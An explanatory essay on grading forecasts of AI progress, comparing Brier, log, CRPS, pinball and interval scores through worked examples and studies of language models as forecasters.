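# Grading AI capability forecasts by the size of the surprise

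## What a yes-or-no grade leaves out

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by a stated date. They come from fitted trend lines, simulations, individual experts and large crowds, and any of these sources can be called a forecasting model. Once the date has passed, somebody usually marks the forecast right or wrong. A forecast counts as a miss whether an AI system slightly exceeds what the forecaster expected or exceeds it by so much that the forecaster's whole picture of the field looks doubtful. Anyone who wants to rely on the next forecast needs a finer grade to judge how much a far miss should count against the forecasting model.

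### Scores, questions and probabilities

Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems, often by the percentage solved. Forecasters usually try to predict the best score any system will have reached by a certain day. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the website AI Digest surveyed forecasters about 2025, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

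People can grade a forecast only if they agreed beforehand on what would count. Forecasters therefore work with questions that have written rules, and settling a question under those rules is called its resolution. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast, compares the rules to a legal contract. One of its questions asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. It resolved "no" because the rate dropped below 5% before the period ended. Later events can also make a question impossible to grade. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI then deleted that category from its framework.

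A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability, but a forecaster predicting a quantity, such as a benchmark score, can give a density forecast, which spreads probability over all the possible values. On Metaculus, people do this by dragging a slider to shape a bell curve. Half of the probability lies below the curve's median, and a quarter lies below its 25th percentile. Surveys often collect only a few of these percentiles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more.

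The percentile of the outcome is the share of a forecast's probability that lay below what happened. For example, the State of AI Report is an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the coming year. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters guessed how many of the 2020 edition's predictions its writers would later call correct. Their pooled forecast had a median of 4.0, a 25th percentile of 3.0 and a 75th percentile of 4.95. The answer was 5, just above the 75th percentile. This was a mild surprise, since an outcome that high should happen about one time in four.

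### The Brier score

The usual grade for a probability on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result:

(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Brier scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI raised both ratings, so the forecasts score 0.16 and 0.49, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

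Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), while at the US Weather Bureau. He worried that forecasters would give whatever forecast graded best instead of saying what they believed. His version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the score that today's version does. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time, which was how often it had rained, would have scored 0.42.

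The worry about gaming explains the squaring. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected grade, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, lacks this property. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy gives forecasters no reason to report honest probabilities, because 51% and 99% get the same mark.

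Skill at predicting rare events barely affects an average Brier score, which is a weakness when grading forecasts of big surprises. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips averages about 0.1, and this lower score makes them look like the better forecaster.

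### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions. Every edition since 2018 has made about ten predictions or slightly fewer, and a year later the writers grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a short reason. Because they grade their own predictions, they tell readers to treat the partials with suspicion. Through the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% if a partial earns half a point.

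A partial can mean the right event at the wrong size, the right trend but the wrong company, or a threshold that the world approached but did not cross. Size therefore affects the grade only through this one middle category, and the success rate can depend heavily on how much credit a partial gets. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partials, so the success rate for that year is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half a point each.

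The reasons given on State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, show how much outcomes with the same grade can differ. One hit is a 2022 prediction that more than $100 million would go to organisations working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The scorecard cites the up to $4 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2023, while another State of AI Report page, *The Calls We Got Right*, cites the $450 million it raised in May 2023. The amount raised was 4.5 times or up to 40 times the predicted minimum, depending on which deal one counts, and the prediction is a hit either way. Another hit was the prediction of a first model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), after which Microsoft demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion.

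One prediction graded as a hit fell short of its target. The 2021 edition predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with a tenth of the parameters. The best score was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million, more than a point short and about a fifth of the size. By the published definition, that looks like a partial. A 2019 prediction that a quantum computing breakthrough would set off at least five new startups was graded a partial because the writers could find only about four.

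The misses are just as mixed. In 2023 the writers expected someone to spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, and their verdict was "Not quite yet". In 2021 they expected the chip-equipment maker ASML to reach a market value of $500 billion, but a year later it was worth about $165 billion. In 2024 they expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. A yes-or-no grade counts each of these as one miss, although the first forecast was close, the second was three times too high and the third got the direction wrong.

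It is also hard to say whether 48% is a good hit rate. The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their calls concern unlikely events, and they say they prefer calls that are "wrong in an informative way". They may well be right, but the record is consistent with both underconfidence and overconfidence. If they had privately given each call a 30% chance, they should have expected about 21 hits, and their 33 would mean they were underconfident. If they had given each call an 80% chance, they should have expected about 55, and 33 would mean they were seriously overconfident.

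### Two forecasters and a bar of 40

An invented example separates these problems. Two people use bell curves to forecast the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year. Forecaster A expects 30 points with a standard deviation of 5, which gives about a two-in-three chance of a result between 25 and 35. Forecaster B expects 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so B expects slower progress but is much less certain. Someone then asks them a yes-or-no question about whether the score will reach 40.

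For both A and B, 40 is two standard deviations above the middle of the curve, so both answer 2.3% and get the same grade whatever happens.

| Result | Reaches 40? | Brier score, A and B alike | Standard deviations from A's middle | Standard deviations from B's middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0.0005 | −4 | −1 |
| 39 | no | 0.0005 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| 41 | yes | 0.955 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| 80 | yes | 0.955 | +10 | +6 |

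If the result rises from 39 to 41, the grade goes from nearly perfect to nearly the worst possible, but a further rise to 80 doesn't change the grade. A result of 10 is quite ordinary for B and very surprising for A, yet both get full marks.

The two bell curves do contain the missing information. Both give the score a 1-in-44 chance of reaching 40. When it does, it should average about 42 if A's curve is right and about 44 if B's is. A score of 41 is thus a "yes" that A and B both allowed for, as an unlucky draw. But B's curve gives a score of 80 or more about one chance in a billion, and A's gives it far less, so the sensible conclusion is that both curves were wrong, and A's more so.

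The threshold hides how far the result went, and grading only hit or miss also leaves out how unlikely the forecaster had said the outcome was. Suppose a third forecaster had given a 45% chance of reaching 40. On a scorecard without probabilities, all three forecasters said "probably not" and all three missed. With probabilities, the third gets a Brier score of 0.30, against 0.955 for A and B, which fairly reflects that A and B were more surprised. Putting a probability on a yes-or-no question therefore captures how surprising it was that the result reached the threshold, but not how far past it the result went.

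The Brier score captures the size of the surprise only partly, because it cannot exceed 1. A forecaster who had given the event a one-in-a-million chance would score 1.000, hardly worse than A's 0.955. The log score keeps getting worse as the stated probability shrinks. The next section covers it, along with a version of the Brier score for whole curves.

Even when a question asks for a number instead of a yes or no, the score may not reflect how far the forecast was from the result. Numeric questions often have a fixed range. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, when a result falls outside that range, the platform scores the forecast as if the question had been whether the value would pass the bound. A question about US core inflation in 2021, for example, had an upper bound of 6.5% and resolved as "more than 6.5".

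### Why people ask yes-or-no questions anyway

Yes-or-no questions are easy to write, answer and settle, and forecasters can learn from the quick feedback. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make this case in *False Dichotomy Alert*, drawing on their programme's record in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, where the questions would resolve soon. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The term superforecaster comes from these tournaments and refers to people with an exceptional record in them. It would be hard to collect that much evidence about anyone's skill by asking for full curves on a few questions that resolve slowly.

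Some decisions do depend on a single threshold. The 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards are due at that level, the developer needs to know the chance that a system will reach it. But a system that far exceeds one threshold may have passed the next one too.

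The main objection comes from Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that being good at yes-or-no forecasts need not make anyone good at handling consequences, because consequences vary in size. His example is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets against it because a fall, though less likely, could be enormous. Under a bell curve, results that pass a very high threshold exceed it by only a small fraction on average, so a "yes" is enough to estimate their size roughly. Under a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, the average result beyond the threshold is a fixed multiple of it, however high the threshold is. With a tail index of 1.15, one of Taleb's illustrations, that multiple is nearly 8, so a "yes" gives very little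 information about size.

How much this matters for AI forecasts depends on the quantity being forecast. Investment and revenue have no obvious ceiling, and the $100 million prediction that was followed by a $4 billion deal is the kind of miss Taleb has in mind. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits the size of a miss, but A's example shows that a forecast can still be far off.

Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme outcomes call for full probability distributions and for harsher scoring rules such as the log score. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, makes a similar point in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. It criticises a leading test of AI forecasters for asking only yes-or-no questions when most of the firm's clients need a distribution. The tournaments also used questions that their designers put between 10% and 90% likely, which would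 have excluded an outcome that both A and B called a 2.3% chance. Even a very strong tournament record therefore gives little guidance on how much trust either of them should lose over a score of 80.

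## Scoring rules for forecasts given as distributions

A and B each forecast a full distribution, but with a single threshold at 40, each got the same grade for a result of 41 as for a result of 80. To use the rest of the distribution, a grader needs a formula that takes both the whole forecast and the actual result. Statisticians have proposed many of these formulas, called scoring rules, and judge them first by whether they are proper.

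### Why the rule has to be proper

Under the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected grade by honestly reporting the probability of an event. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, apply the same standard to whole distributions. They call a rule strictly proper if the honest report gets a better expected grade than any other report.

Improper rules can look perfectly sensible. Metaculus gives the example of a rule whose score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and can expect a score of 5/6 × 0.83 + 1/6 × 0.17 = 0.72. Somebody who says 5% can expect 0.80, and somebody who says 0% can expect 0.83. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects

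*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1),

which is a straight line in *p*. A sloping line has its highest point at one end, so the best report is always 0% or 100%, however unsure the forecaster is.

The same problem arises when forecasts are curves. Suppose the grade were the height of the curve at the result. If Forecaster A's actual belief is a bell curve centered on 30 with a standard deviation of 5, A would expect a grade of 0.056 for reporting it honestly and 0.078 for reporting a standard deviation of 1 instead, so this rule rewards people for overstating their confidence.

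Grading a forecast by the distance between its median and the result is proper but not strictly proper. An honest median gets the best expected grade, but the forecaster can report any width without changing that grade. This rule is inadequate here because the size of the surprise depends on the forecast's width.

### The log score

For a yes-or-no question, the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a curve, it is the logarithm of the curve's height at the result:

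log score = ln *f*(*y*), where *f* is the forecaster's density and *y* is the result.

The density is a probability per unit. A's curve has a height of 0.0071 at 41, which means about a 0.7% chance for each point near 41, so A's log score is ln 0.0071, or about −4.9. Higher scores are better, but many papers flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the rule to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

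For a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the formula becomes

log score = −ln *σ* − 0.92 − *z*²/2,

where *z* is the miss in standard deviations and 0.92 is half the logarithm of 2π. The first term is a charge for vagueness, and doubling the width costs 0.69 nats whatever happens. The last term is a charge for the miss, and it grows with the square of the distance.

The log score is proper because misreporting never raises a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on but reports *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on has an expected gain of Σ *q* ln(*p*/*q*) over reporting honestly. Since ln *t* is never more than *t* − 1, this gain is at most Σ *p* − Σ *q* = 0, and it is zero only when the reports match the beliefs. In the die example, the honest 17% has an expected log score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for reporting 5% and −0.50 for reporting 30%.

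The log score is very lopsided. Metaculus warns its users that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

The log score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the result, a property statisticians call locality. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), it is the only strictly proper rule that is local. A local rule ignores how close a forecast came to the result. Suppose one forecaster spreads all of their probability evenly between 42 and 44, another spreads it between 0 and 2, and the result is 41. Both gave the result no chance, so both score minus infinity, although the first missed by only one point.

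### CRPS: a Brier score at every threshold

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives a forecast credit for being close to the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* attributes the score to Matheson and Winkler (1976). One can build it from the Brier score.

Start with the question of whether the benchmark score will reach 40, and then ask the same question about 30, 31, 32 and every other value. The forecaster's curve already contains an answer to each. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the result will be *x* or lower. Once the result *y* is known, the statement "the result is *x* or lower" is either true (1) or false (0), so the forecaster has a Brier score at *x*:

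(*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})²,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Multiply each Brier score by the gap between neighbouring thresholds, add them all up, and let the gap shrink towards zero. The sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

With a result of 41, A's Brier score is 0.0005 at a threshold of 20, 0.25 at 30, 0.71 at 35 and 0.955 at 40. It drops to almost zero at 45, because A was nearly certain, correctly, that the result would be below 45. Adding up A's scores at thresholds one point apart gives 8.2. B had given a 50% chance to a result of 20 or lower, so B's Brier score reaches 0.25 ten points earlier than A's, and B's total is 15.5.

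The result is in the units of the quantity itself, so A's 8.2 means 8.2 benchmark points. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the result. A second formula for CRPS, which *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives, makes this easier to see:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast to the result) − ½ (average distance between two random draws from the forecast).

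The first part measures how far off the forecast was. The second part is a discount for stated uncertainty, which for a bell curve is 0.56 standard deviations, or 2.8 points for A and 5.6 for B. Under this formula, if the result is 41, the forecaster who said 42 to 44 scores 1.7 and the one who said 0 to 2 scores 39.7.

Economists often prefer CRPS to the log score. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses it because it gives credit for near misses and is less sensitive to outliers.

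### When the forecaster gives only a few percentiles

A log score needs the whole curve, which a survey with three or five percentiles doesn't supply. A grader could guess the shape between and beyond the percentiles, but the guess matters most in the tails, where the survey says least. The pinball loss avoids the problem by grading each percentile separately. If the forecaster's percentile at level *τ* (0.9 for the 90th) is *u* and the result is *y*, the loss is

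*τ*(*y* − *u*) if the result is above *u*, and (1 − *τ*)(*u* − *y*) if it is below.

The penalty per point is therefore nine times as large for a result above the 90th percentile as for one below it. These weights make the rule proper, because raising *u* by one point reduces the penalty by *τ* if the result lands above *u* and increases it by 1 − *τ* if the result lands below. In expectation, these changes cancel exactly when the forecaster believes that the chance of landing below *u* is *τ*, which is what the 90th percentile means when *τ* = 0.9.

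*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* also notes that pinball losses on a finer and finer grid of percentiles converge to CRPS. Twice the average loss over all levels equals CRPS, and five levels can come close. For a result of 41, doubling the average loss at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles gives 8.3 for A and 15.5 for B, almost the same as the full calculation.

Forecasters who give only a range get an interval score. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the result with probability 1 − *α*, it is

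(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (the distance by which the result fell outside the range).

The interval score is the width of the forecast range plus, when the result falls outside the range, a multiple of the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better. The multiple is 4 for a 50% range and 10 for an 80% range. The Metaculus forecast of how many State of AI Report predictions would come true had a middle 50% from 3.0 to 4.95, and the answer was 5. Its score is 1.95 + 4 × 0.05 = 2.15, nearly all of it from the width. A's 80% range ran from 23.6 to 36.4, so a result of 41 gives A a score of 12.8 + 10 × 4.6, or about 59. B's wider range, from 7.2 to 32.8, gives B a score of about 107.

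### A and B under both rules

| Result | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.5 | −3.7 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| 39 | −4.1 | −5.0 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| 41 | −4.9 | −5.4 | 8.2 | 15.5 |
| 80 | −52.5 | −21.2 | 47.2 | 54.4 |

The grade no longer jumps between 39 and 41, and a result of 80 now gets a far worse grade than 41. The two rules rank the forecasters in the same order for results of 10, 39 and 41, but not for 80, where B is ahead by 31 nats on the log score and A is ahead by 7 points on CRPS.

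The log score favors B because it depends only on the height of each curve at the result, 80. That was ten standard deviations from the middle of A's curve and six from the middle of B's, so B's curve was about 40 trillion times higher there (a ratio known as a Bayes factor). CRPS favors A because, for misses this large, it is just the distance from the result to the middle of the curve minus the discount for uncertainty. The distance was 50 points for A and 60 for B. B's larger discount offsets less than 3 points of that difference, so A stays about 7 points ahead however high the result goes. On the log score, B takes the lead once the result passes about 43.

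Which verdict matters depends on the use. Someone planning around one number would have been slightly better off with A's, but someone relying on A's statement that a score above 50 was practically impossible would have been much worse off. The log score is the better guide to how far to trust a forecasting model's stated uncertainty. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* similarly argues that rules based on distance can produce "unfortunate" evaluations, and A's win at 80 is arguably one.

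According to the paper, converting forecasts to another scale, for example from percentages to log-odds, leaves the gap between two log scores unchanged but can change which forecaster does better on CRPS. A CRPS ranking of AI forecasts can therefore depend on the chosen scale.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that CRPS also can't distinguish forecasts whose errors are the same size but in opposite directions. For example, if an outcome really has a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold, a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 9.9% have the same expected Brier score at that threshold. On the log score, the expected penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 5% is nine times the penalty for saying 9.9%. If exceeding the threshold means that an AI has a dangerous capability, most people would rather have the forecaster who said 9.9%.

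### Improbable is not the same as surprising

A log score of −4.9 means little by itself, because the score depends on the units and on how spread out the forecast was. Measuring the benchmark from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 would add 4.6 to every forecaster's score. B's curve is low everywhere, so even a result at its middle would score only −3.2.

A result is surprising when it was much less probable than the results the forecaster expected to see, so a low probability alone does not make it surprising. For example, every 13-card bridge hand has the same chance of being dealt, 1 in 635,013,559,600. Players know they will get a very improbable hand, so they aren't surprised when they do.

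One can measure this by subtracting the actual log score from the score that the forecaster should have expected if their own curve was right. For a bell curve, the term for width cancels and leaves a simple formula:

excess surprise = (*z*² − 1)/2 nats.

If the curve is right, excess surprise averages zero over many questions. It is −0.5 for a result at the center of the curve and 0 for a result one standard deviation away. With a result of 41, excess surprise is 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B. A's is slightly higher, even though A has the better log score, because its curve is narrower. With a result of 80, excess surprise is 49.5 for A and 17.5 for B.

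Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had proposed a similar measure in 1948. His surprise index divides the probability one should expect to see, on average, by the probability of what happened. It is 1 for any bridge hand, because all hands are equally likely. For a bell curve, it equals *e* raised to *z*²/2, divided by the square root of 2. At 41, the index is 8 for A and 6 for B. At 80, it is about 46 million for B and a 22-digit number for A.

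Neither measure is a good way to decide which forecaster is better, because neither is a proper scoring rule. Someone who gave every benchmark forecast a standard deviation of 1,000 points would never be surprised. Excess surprise is useful for checking whether a forecaster's curve can be right, but the log score is better for comparing two forecasters.

### Checking many forecasts at once

It is hard to tell from one result whether a forecaster's curves are generally too narrow. With many questions, a grader can record the percentile of the forecaster's curve at which each outcome fell. If the curves are right, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends plotting them as a histogram. If the percentiles pile up at both ends, the curves were too narrow, and if they form a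 hump in the middle, the curves were too wide. A pile at the top means that the forecaster kept guessing too low.

A simpler method is to check whether about 80% of results fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. This requires many questions. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect 16 results inside, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) ran this sort of check on 24 language models. Its benchmark asks the models to forecast simulated worlds, including FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. At most 25% of results should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile, but 55.8% did at the longest horizon, 150 turns ahead. The error was even larger for forecasts of historical US measles outbreaks, where 82.3% of results exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks.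 The models were forecasting growth and kept placing their upper percentiles too low.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everybody else. The second forecast is worse calibrated but more helpful, and a proper scoring rule ranks it higher. Its Brier scores add up to 0.85 over the 100 questions, against 0.99 for the even spread. Calibration checks, much like yes-or-no grades, also stop distinguishing between misses beyond a certain size. For A, results of 80 and 200 both land at the 100th percentile.

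### When one far miss swamps the average

Suppose A and B forecast 20 similar benchmarks, and the results on 19 of them are drawn from A's distribution. On those 19, A's log score should average about −3.0 nats and B's about −3.8. If the result on the 20th is 80, A's overall average drops to −5.5 and B's only to −4.7. B now looks like the better forecaster because of one question, which accounts for almost half of A's total penalty. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) describes this sensitivity to outliers as a known feature of the log score.

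A defender of the log score can say that A deserved the bad score, because A had in effect ruled out the result and anybody who acted on that forecast would have been badly hurt. But a forecast can also miss by a lot because the question was resolved wrongly. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a constant fraction of questions resolve wrongly, forecasters can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting their true probabilities. They cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one set of automatically resolved questions, which is far too high to safely forecast 99.9%.

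One response is to cap the penalty. Metaculus adds a small constant to every density before taking the logarithm, equal to 1% of the height of a flat forecast over the question's whole range. On a question that runs from 0 to 100, the log score then can't fall below about −9.2. If the outcome is 80, A and B would both hit this floor, so the cap also erases the difference between their scores. It also makes the rule slightly improper, because a forecaster whose honest density is below the added constant can move that probability elsewhere with almost no penalty.

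Forecasters can also protect themselves from extreme penalties. Suppose A had put 95% of the probability on the bell curve and spread the other 5% evenly from 0 to 100, to allow for being completely wrong about the field. This would have lowered A's score by at most 0.05 nats on an ordinary question. On the question where the result was 80, A would have scored −7.6 instead of −52.5, and A's average over the 20 questions would have been about −3.3, well above B's. This seems better than a cap, since the allowance is part of the forecast and the grader can hold A to it.

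Switching to CRPS is a third reply. In the example, A averages 5.0 and B 9.0, so the bad question doesn't change the order. But CRPS isn't immune to outliers when the quantity itself can take enormous values. (Some statisticians go the other way and weight scores towards extreme outcomes on purpose, which brings problems of its own.)

### Same forecasts, opposite rankings

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) found that the choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of forecasters. The study ordered 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard benchmarks. The models read a report on a half-played game of FreeCiv and answered pairs of questions about it. One question in each pair was yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be bigger at turn 180 than at turn 60.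 The other asked for five percentiles of a quantity, such as the size of the treasury.

On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to have better Brier scores. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45, where +1 would mean the two rankings were identical. On the numeric questions, scored with CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse.

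To rule out a difference in the skills tested by the two kinds of question, the researchers used the same five percentiles to calculate the probability that each result would exceed a middling value, for the four quantities that often fell during a game. The correlation with capability was +0.50 for the Brier scores of these probabilities and −0.51 for CRPS on the same forecasts.

The cause was in the upper percentiles. More capable models responded to growth by raising their 90th percentile, but left their 10th percentile about where it was. This helped when the growth continued, but when a war or a collapse ended it, the raised percentile was far above the result and the pinball loss was large. The correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. Yet the more capable models were also better calibrated there.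 Across all the models, only 61% of results fell below the stated 90th percentile, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. They were right to allow for more growth, but had large losses when it stopped.

Simulated epidemics showed the same pattern. The correlation was −0.62 when cases grew exponentially and then fell after an intervention, and +0.61 for a series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The reversal also appeared in real data on Covid cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, though the researchers chose those datasets knowing that the trend had broken. For pre-vaccine measles, which they didn't select that way, the correlation was −0.41 at 20 weeks. In one forecast of Brazil's late-1980s hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that prices might stabilise after a currency reform. Its forecast followed the trend anyway, and the median was about seven million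 times too high.

A miss like that shows why the rules give different results. A Brier score can't exceed 1, while a CRPS of several million can outweigh hundreds of ordinary forecasts. Forecasts of an exponentially growing quantity can overshoot without limit but undershoot only down to zero, so CRPS in raw units penalizes overestimates of growth much more than underestimates. Merrill and colleagues argue that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to catch. That is reasonable for hospital beds but less clearly so for AI investment or computing power, where many forecasters would rather measure such a miss as a ratio.

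The finding about capable models may not be general either. Without the treasury questions, the most volatile set, the longest-horizon correlation shrank to −0.26 for the other quantities that often fell, and a correlation that small could easily be chance. The newer *ForecastBench-Sim*, from many of the same researchers, shows more capable models doing better on the CRPS-style score too, with correlations of +0.82 in a city simulator, +0.75 in an epidemic simulator and +0.59 in FreeCiv. Its FreeCiv set has no numeric treasury questions, and it divides each score by a typical range for that kind of quantity, so one volatile series can't dominate the results as easily. The May result is still good evidence that two proper rules can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, but it is weaker evidence that more capable forecasters make worse forecasts.

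An earlier version of the benchmark by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game. The researchers now replay each world 1,000 times from the same starting point to estimate the true probability of every outcome. A forecast's grade is its expected score minus the expected score of somebody who knew those probabilities, so an unlucky draw no longer counts against the forecaster. For ordinary yes-or-no questions, this excess is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, (*p* − *q*)², which is the only part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecast. For events with a true chance of 5% or less, the squared gap is tiny for any forecast below 5%, so the researchers use the log score's excess in bits. For quantities, they use pinball losses at five percentiles. Forecasts of real AI progress can't be graded this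 way, because nobody can replay real events to estimate their probabilities.

### What Metaculus chose

Metaculus uses the log score for every kind of question. Metaculus says that the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and that forecasting consequential events with such probabilities is one of its main goals. It also considered a distance-sensitive rule for numeric questions. Many users found it counterintuitive that the log score gives no credit for being close, but many also found distance-sensitive scores unintuitive for curves with two peaks. A survey of users came out fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score.

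Users see the log score only in converted form. The Baseline score rescales it so that a completely flat forecast gets 0 and a perfect yes-or-no forecast gets 100. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. This allows comparison between people who answered questions of different difficulty.

Because of the rescaling and the floor, Metaculus can penalize a far miss on a numeric question less than a narrow miss on a yes-or-no question. If A and B had each entered a 2.3% chance on a yes-or-no question about whether the benchmark score would reach 40, a result of 41 would have earned each of them a Baseline score of about −446. If they had entered their curves on a numeric question running from 0 to 100, the same result would have earned A about −16 and B about −40. A result of 80 on the numeric question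 would have earned them both −230, which is the lowest score it allows and about half the yes-or-no penalty for a result of 41.

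## Measuring a miss on a benchmark scale

The CRPS grades for A and B were in benchmark points. There are good reasons to doubt the assumption behind this, that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Under that assumption, a forecast of 2% with a result of 12% missed by as much as a forecast of 45% with a result of 55%.

### Ten points at the bottom, middle and top

Suppose three benchmarks each finish the year ten points above the forecast.

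| Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 88% | 98% | 10 | 1.9 |

On the first benchmark, the best system solved six times as many tasks as the forecaster expected. On the third, it failed only a sixth as many. On the second, it solved about a fifth more, which seems a much milder surprise. Log-odds reflect this difference. They are the natural logarithm of a score divided by its shortfall from 100%,

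log-odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)),

so 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 1.99 and 98% becomes 3.89.

The case for log-odds comes from the Rasch model, a simple model of tests that statisticians also use for school exams. It gives each system an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the log-odds of solving the task are *a* − *d*. One more unit of ability then adds 1 to the log-odds on every task.

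But a benchmark score averages over many tasks, and the rule can fail for the average. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark have a difficulty of −4 and the other half have a difficulty of +4. A system with an ability of −1 scores 48%, and one with an ability of +1 scores 52%. The two-unit difference in ability changes the log-odds of the total score by only 0.16, because nearly all the tasks are too easy or too hard for the difference to affect the results much.

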